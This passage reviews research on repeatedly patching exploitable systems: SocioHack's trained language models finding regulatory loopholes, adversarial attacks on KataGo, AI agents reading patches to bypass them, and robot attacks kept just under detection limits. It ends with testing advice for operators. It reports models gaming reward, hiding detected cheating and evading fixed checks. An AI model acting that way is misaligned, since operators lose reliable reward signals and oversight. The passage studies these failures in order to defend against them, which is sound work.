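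### SocioHack

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested repeated patching more systematically in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 reconstruct real regulations on subjects such as airline tickets and drug patents, with loopholes that were later closed. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those in invented worlds.

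For the real regulations, the researchers removed the amendments that had closed the loopholes. They then gave a language model the remaining rules and the scoring system, without asking it to look for loopholes. Each round of training works like this:

1. The model writes several plans for getting a high score.
2. A second model, which never changes, works out what actions each plan involves, what would happen and what score it would get.
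3. A plan that breaks an earlier patch earns nothing. The others earn reward according to how their scores rank, plus a bonus for beating the best score so far.
4. Training adjusts the first model to make high-reward plans more likely.
5. Each successful exploit becomes a written patch, which the model sees in the next round.

The trained models rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the historical loopholes. An untrained model found 53.75 per cent when it produced the same number of plans, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. In the invented worlds, the untrained model found 60.60 per cent and the trained models found 52.10 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that a model will find many loopholes when it is only trying to score well, but weaker evidence that it needs training to find them.

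Liu and colleagues then extended five of the runs from 10 rounds to 100:

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 (the start) |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

New loopholes kept accumulating throughout the longer runs, and some became subtler. In the drug patent and credit card systems, later plans used the same exploit, adapted to the wording of the patches. Liu and colleagues conclude that finding and patching loopholes does not settle into a stable state.

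The table also supports a more hopeful reading. In three of the five systems, the highest score came within the first dozen or so rounds, so later exploits were worth less. In four of the five, no plans passed in the final round, which may mean that the patches had blocked everything the model was trying by then. The patches may also have blocked honest plans. An operator could check for this by submitting some honest plans after each patch to see whether they still pass.

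### Why larger penalties made little difference

SocioHack's scoring systems include penalties. In the social media system, for example, a post that reaches its audience earns 20 points, a removed post loses 10 and a suspended account loses 100. Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties by up to 20 without changing the gains. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the models still found most of the historical loopholes.

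For example, suppose two plans each gain 500 points, but one has a 50 per cent chance of getting the account suspended and the other has a 1 per cent chance.

| | Average score, normal penalty | Average score, penalty × 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with a 50% risk | 450 | −500 |
| Plan with a 1% risk | 499 | 480 |

The larger penalty makes the clumsy plan worthless but barely affects the careful one. More generally, when operators penalise the cheating they detect, agents can learn to hide it.

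Changes to the training method did not help much either. On three of the rule systems, the model found an average of 70 per cent of the loopholes with ordinary training. Making its plans less varied reduced this to 57 per cent, the best result of any defence tried. But agents also need variety to discover good honest strategies, so this defence could slow the learning the operator wants.

### Patching the score or the mechanism

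Liu and colleagues think exploitation continued because many patches addressed the visible score but not the mechanism. In Habitat's pawn-shop loop, for example, if the operators had only banned players from pawning dolls, players could still have made money on crystal balls. A rule that no pawn machine may pay more for an item than the cheapest vending machine charges would have closed the loop for both, and for any item the operators added later.

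The mechanism can be much harder to change in a real institution. In the drug patent system, a company profits by delaying cheaper copies of its drug, and each patch closes one way to do this without making delay unprofitable. The first patch allowed only one 30-month delay per competing product, as a US law did in 2003. The next patches limited payments to competitors for staying out of the market. Such payments became open to antitrust challenge after a Supreme Court decision in 2013. Later patches dealt with minor changes to a drug that extend its protection, for which reforms were still only proposals in 2026.

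SocioHack has limits as a guide to shared environments. The same model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulated the outcomes and judged whether a plan matched a historical loophole. It agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sample judgements, but it may match broad plans to loopholes too readily. It counted one airline plan as matching nine of the ten historical amendments. SocioHack treats that plan's advice to compare fuel surcharges as an attack on a gap in auditing, though any careful traveller might compare them.

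Only one model learned at a time, so no rival could discover a counter and no other agent could copy an exploit. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence that the mechanism exists and don't claim to measure how much damage it would do outside the simulation.

### Go programs and their attackers

Go has a longer record of people repairing a system and then training a new opponent against it. In 2022, researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Amateurs could beat this attacker, but it won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring before KataGo responded to the threat. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that one of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

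An earlier attack had made KataGo pass too soon. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers fixed this with a handwritten rule that KataGo may not pass while it has a legal move outside its own territory. One rule could cover every case because passing is a single action. Nobody had a similar rule for the ring attack, because the error was in how KataGo's neural network evaluated whether stones were safe.

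KataGo's developer therefore changed the program's training in December 2022, starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with rings. *Adversarial policies in Go* also reports that by May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of games even without looking ahead. An operator who tested only the old exploit would have concluded that the repair had worked.

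In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) instead trained new attackers against the repaired versions. They also tested two other defences. One trained an attacker and the defender in turn for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small areas, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The table shows how often new ring attacks won. A visit is one step in the program's search for a move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits per move. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary.

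| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defender still beat all the earlier attackers, usually losing only a few per cent of games, but it remained vulnerable to slightly different attacks. Most of the new attacks still used rings, with changes in size or shape that a human player would find no harder to handle. In SocioHack's terms, the training had patched particular positions without teaching the program the general idea.

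The repairs made attacks more difficult. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker against the nine-round defender, without access to the intermediate versions. It won 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 visits per move, and training it took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender. When the defender used 4,096 visits, the attacker won only 4 per cent. By contrast, the original attack had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at higher visit counts too.

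Results since then are encouraging but incomplete. Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the two types of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). They played 720 games against the original attacker from openings that already contained a ring. The attacker beat an ordinary network 70.44 per cent of the time and the combined one 23.91 per cent. They did not train a new attacker against the combined network. KataGo passed a similar test in 2023, but new attackers later beat it.

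KataGo has also released transformer networks, which misread complicated fights less often, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. KataGo was already superhuman when the ring attack beat it, so better play doesn't guarantee resistance to attack.

### Attacks aimed at the repair

An agent that can inspect a patch may use it to find a way round the fix. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one of them, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found a way round it. The same agents continued from round to round, so the rounds were not independent, and the result doesn't mean that 98 per cent of patches fail.

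Agents can also evade a fixed limit by staying just below it. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), a defender protected a simulated humanoid robot by checking whether its reported position and movement were plausible. One later attack faked progress towards the goal at a rate just under the speed limit. Another fed the robot a false turning motion too small to set off the alarm. The robot reached its goal in 25 of 120 trials of attacks against defences. To look for such attacks, an operator could add up small deviations over time as well as checking each one separately.

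### When repeated patching works

There are conditions under which repeated patching must succeed. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, proved that a defender eventually closes every exploit if four things are true:

- The number of possible exploits is finite and fixed.
- Every open exploit has at least some minimum chance of discovery in each round.
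- The defender repairs every exploit it discovers.
- Later changes never reopen an old exploit.

If there are N exploits and the minimum chance of discovery is ε, the probability that any remain open after t rounds is at most

N(1 − ε)^t

If an operator has a 1 per cent chance of finding each of 1,000 exploits per round, it needs about 990 rounds to be 95 per cent sure of closing them all. With 10,000 exploits, it would need only about 1,220 rounds. With 1,000 exploits and a 0.1 per cent chance of finding each, it would need about 9,900. Exploits that the operator's searches rarely reach are therefore a bigger concern than the total number.

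Patching the mechanism behind a family of exploits closes the whole family at once, so closing every exploit takes fewer rounds. Suppose each round turns up one of 1,000 exploits at random, including ones already closed. If each repair closes only that exploit, closing them all takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the exploits belong to 20 equal families and each repair closes a family, it takes about 72 rounds.

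The first condition fails in an open-ended environment. If each update adds one exploit, and the operator takes an average of 100 rounds to find each exploit, about 100 will be open at any time. The operator will eventually repair each one, but the environment will never be free of exploits. Majumdar and Chavan also distinguish between closing each exploit eventually and having all of them closed at the same time.

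The last condition can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the operator has a 1 per cent chance per round of finding each open exploit, and each closed exploit has a 0.1 per cent chance per round of reopening because of an unrelated change. In the long run, about 9 per cent of the exploits will be open. Testing old exploits after every change can prevent most of this.

The second fails if the operator gradually stops looking. If a search has a 10 per cent chance of finding an exploit in the first month, and the operator halves that chance every month, the search has an 81 per cent chance of never finding the exploit.

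The case for convergence is strongest when the rules produce few enough cases to check them all, as with Habitat's price lists or the four-option version of rock-paper-scissors. Go has too many positions to check, even though its rules fit on a page. An operator of a large environment may still be able to verify a small part, such as the code that transfers money, and keep searching the rest for exploits.

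Majumdar and Chavan also show that a defender can discourage attackers without closing every exploit. If the defender finds and repairs flaws quickly enough, searching for them costs an attacker more than it brings in. That may work against gold sellers, but the operator pays for the search when an agent is in training, and the agent keeps exploring as long as training continues.

### Testing each patch

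A regression test repeats an old failure after every change to check that it hasn't come back. For an exploit, the operator saves the starting state, the steps that worked and the reward they earned. After each patch, the operator can then:

1. Run every saved exploit, along with variants that use different items, wording or timing.
2. Run known honest solutions and confirm that they still earn full reward.
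3. Search for new exploits, starting some agents from scratch and others from versions that used the old exploit.
4. Test the agents with checks that played no part in their training.
5. Record how much computation the search used and how much more the best exploit earned than honest work.

If an exploit works only occasionally, it takes many attempts to test whether a patch has fixed it. An exploit that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of failing 20 times in a row, so an operator who stopped testing after 20 failures could easily think the patch had worked. The chance of 60 failures in a row is about 5 per cent.

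The Go experiments show why both kinds of starting point are useful in the third step. Attackers that began from an existing ring attack learned new versions of it. One that began from an early, less developed attacker learned a different attack, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. That attacker won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits per move. Several searches of each kind are better than one, since even two runs of RAID on the same hockey game produced different lists.

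If 30 independent searches find nothing, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that another search of the same kind has less than about a 10 per cent chance of finding an exploit. A better search method might still find one easily.

The checks in the fourth step show whether agents have learned the task or only how to pass the checks used in training. If agents pass 95 per cent of the training checks but 60 per cent of equally difficult held-back checks, which they have never trained on, they have probably learned only how to pass the training checks. The Avalon-M1 team exposed its agent's compiler lookup table in a similar way. Once an operator uses a held-back check to calculate reward, agents can learn to pass that one too, so the operator needs to keep writing new ones.

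Asking the trained model to review its own plans is a poor substitute for these tests. In SocioHack, the models recognised only 37 per cent of their own loopholes as exploitative.

The searches that show whether repairs worked are likely to take more computation than the repairs themselves. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. An operator who budgets only for the repairs will probably have to skip the searches.
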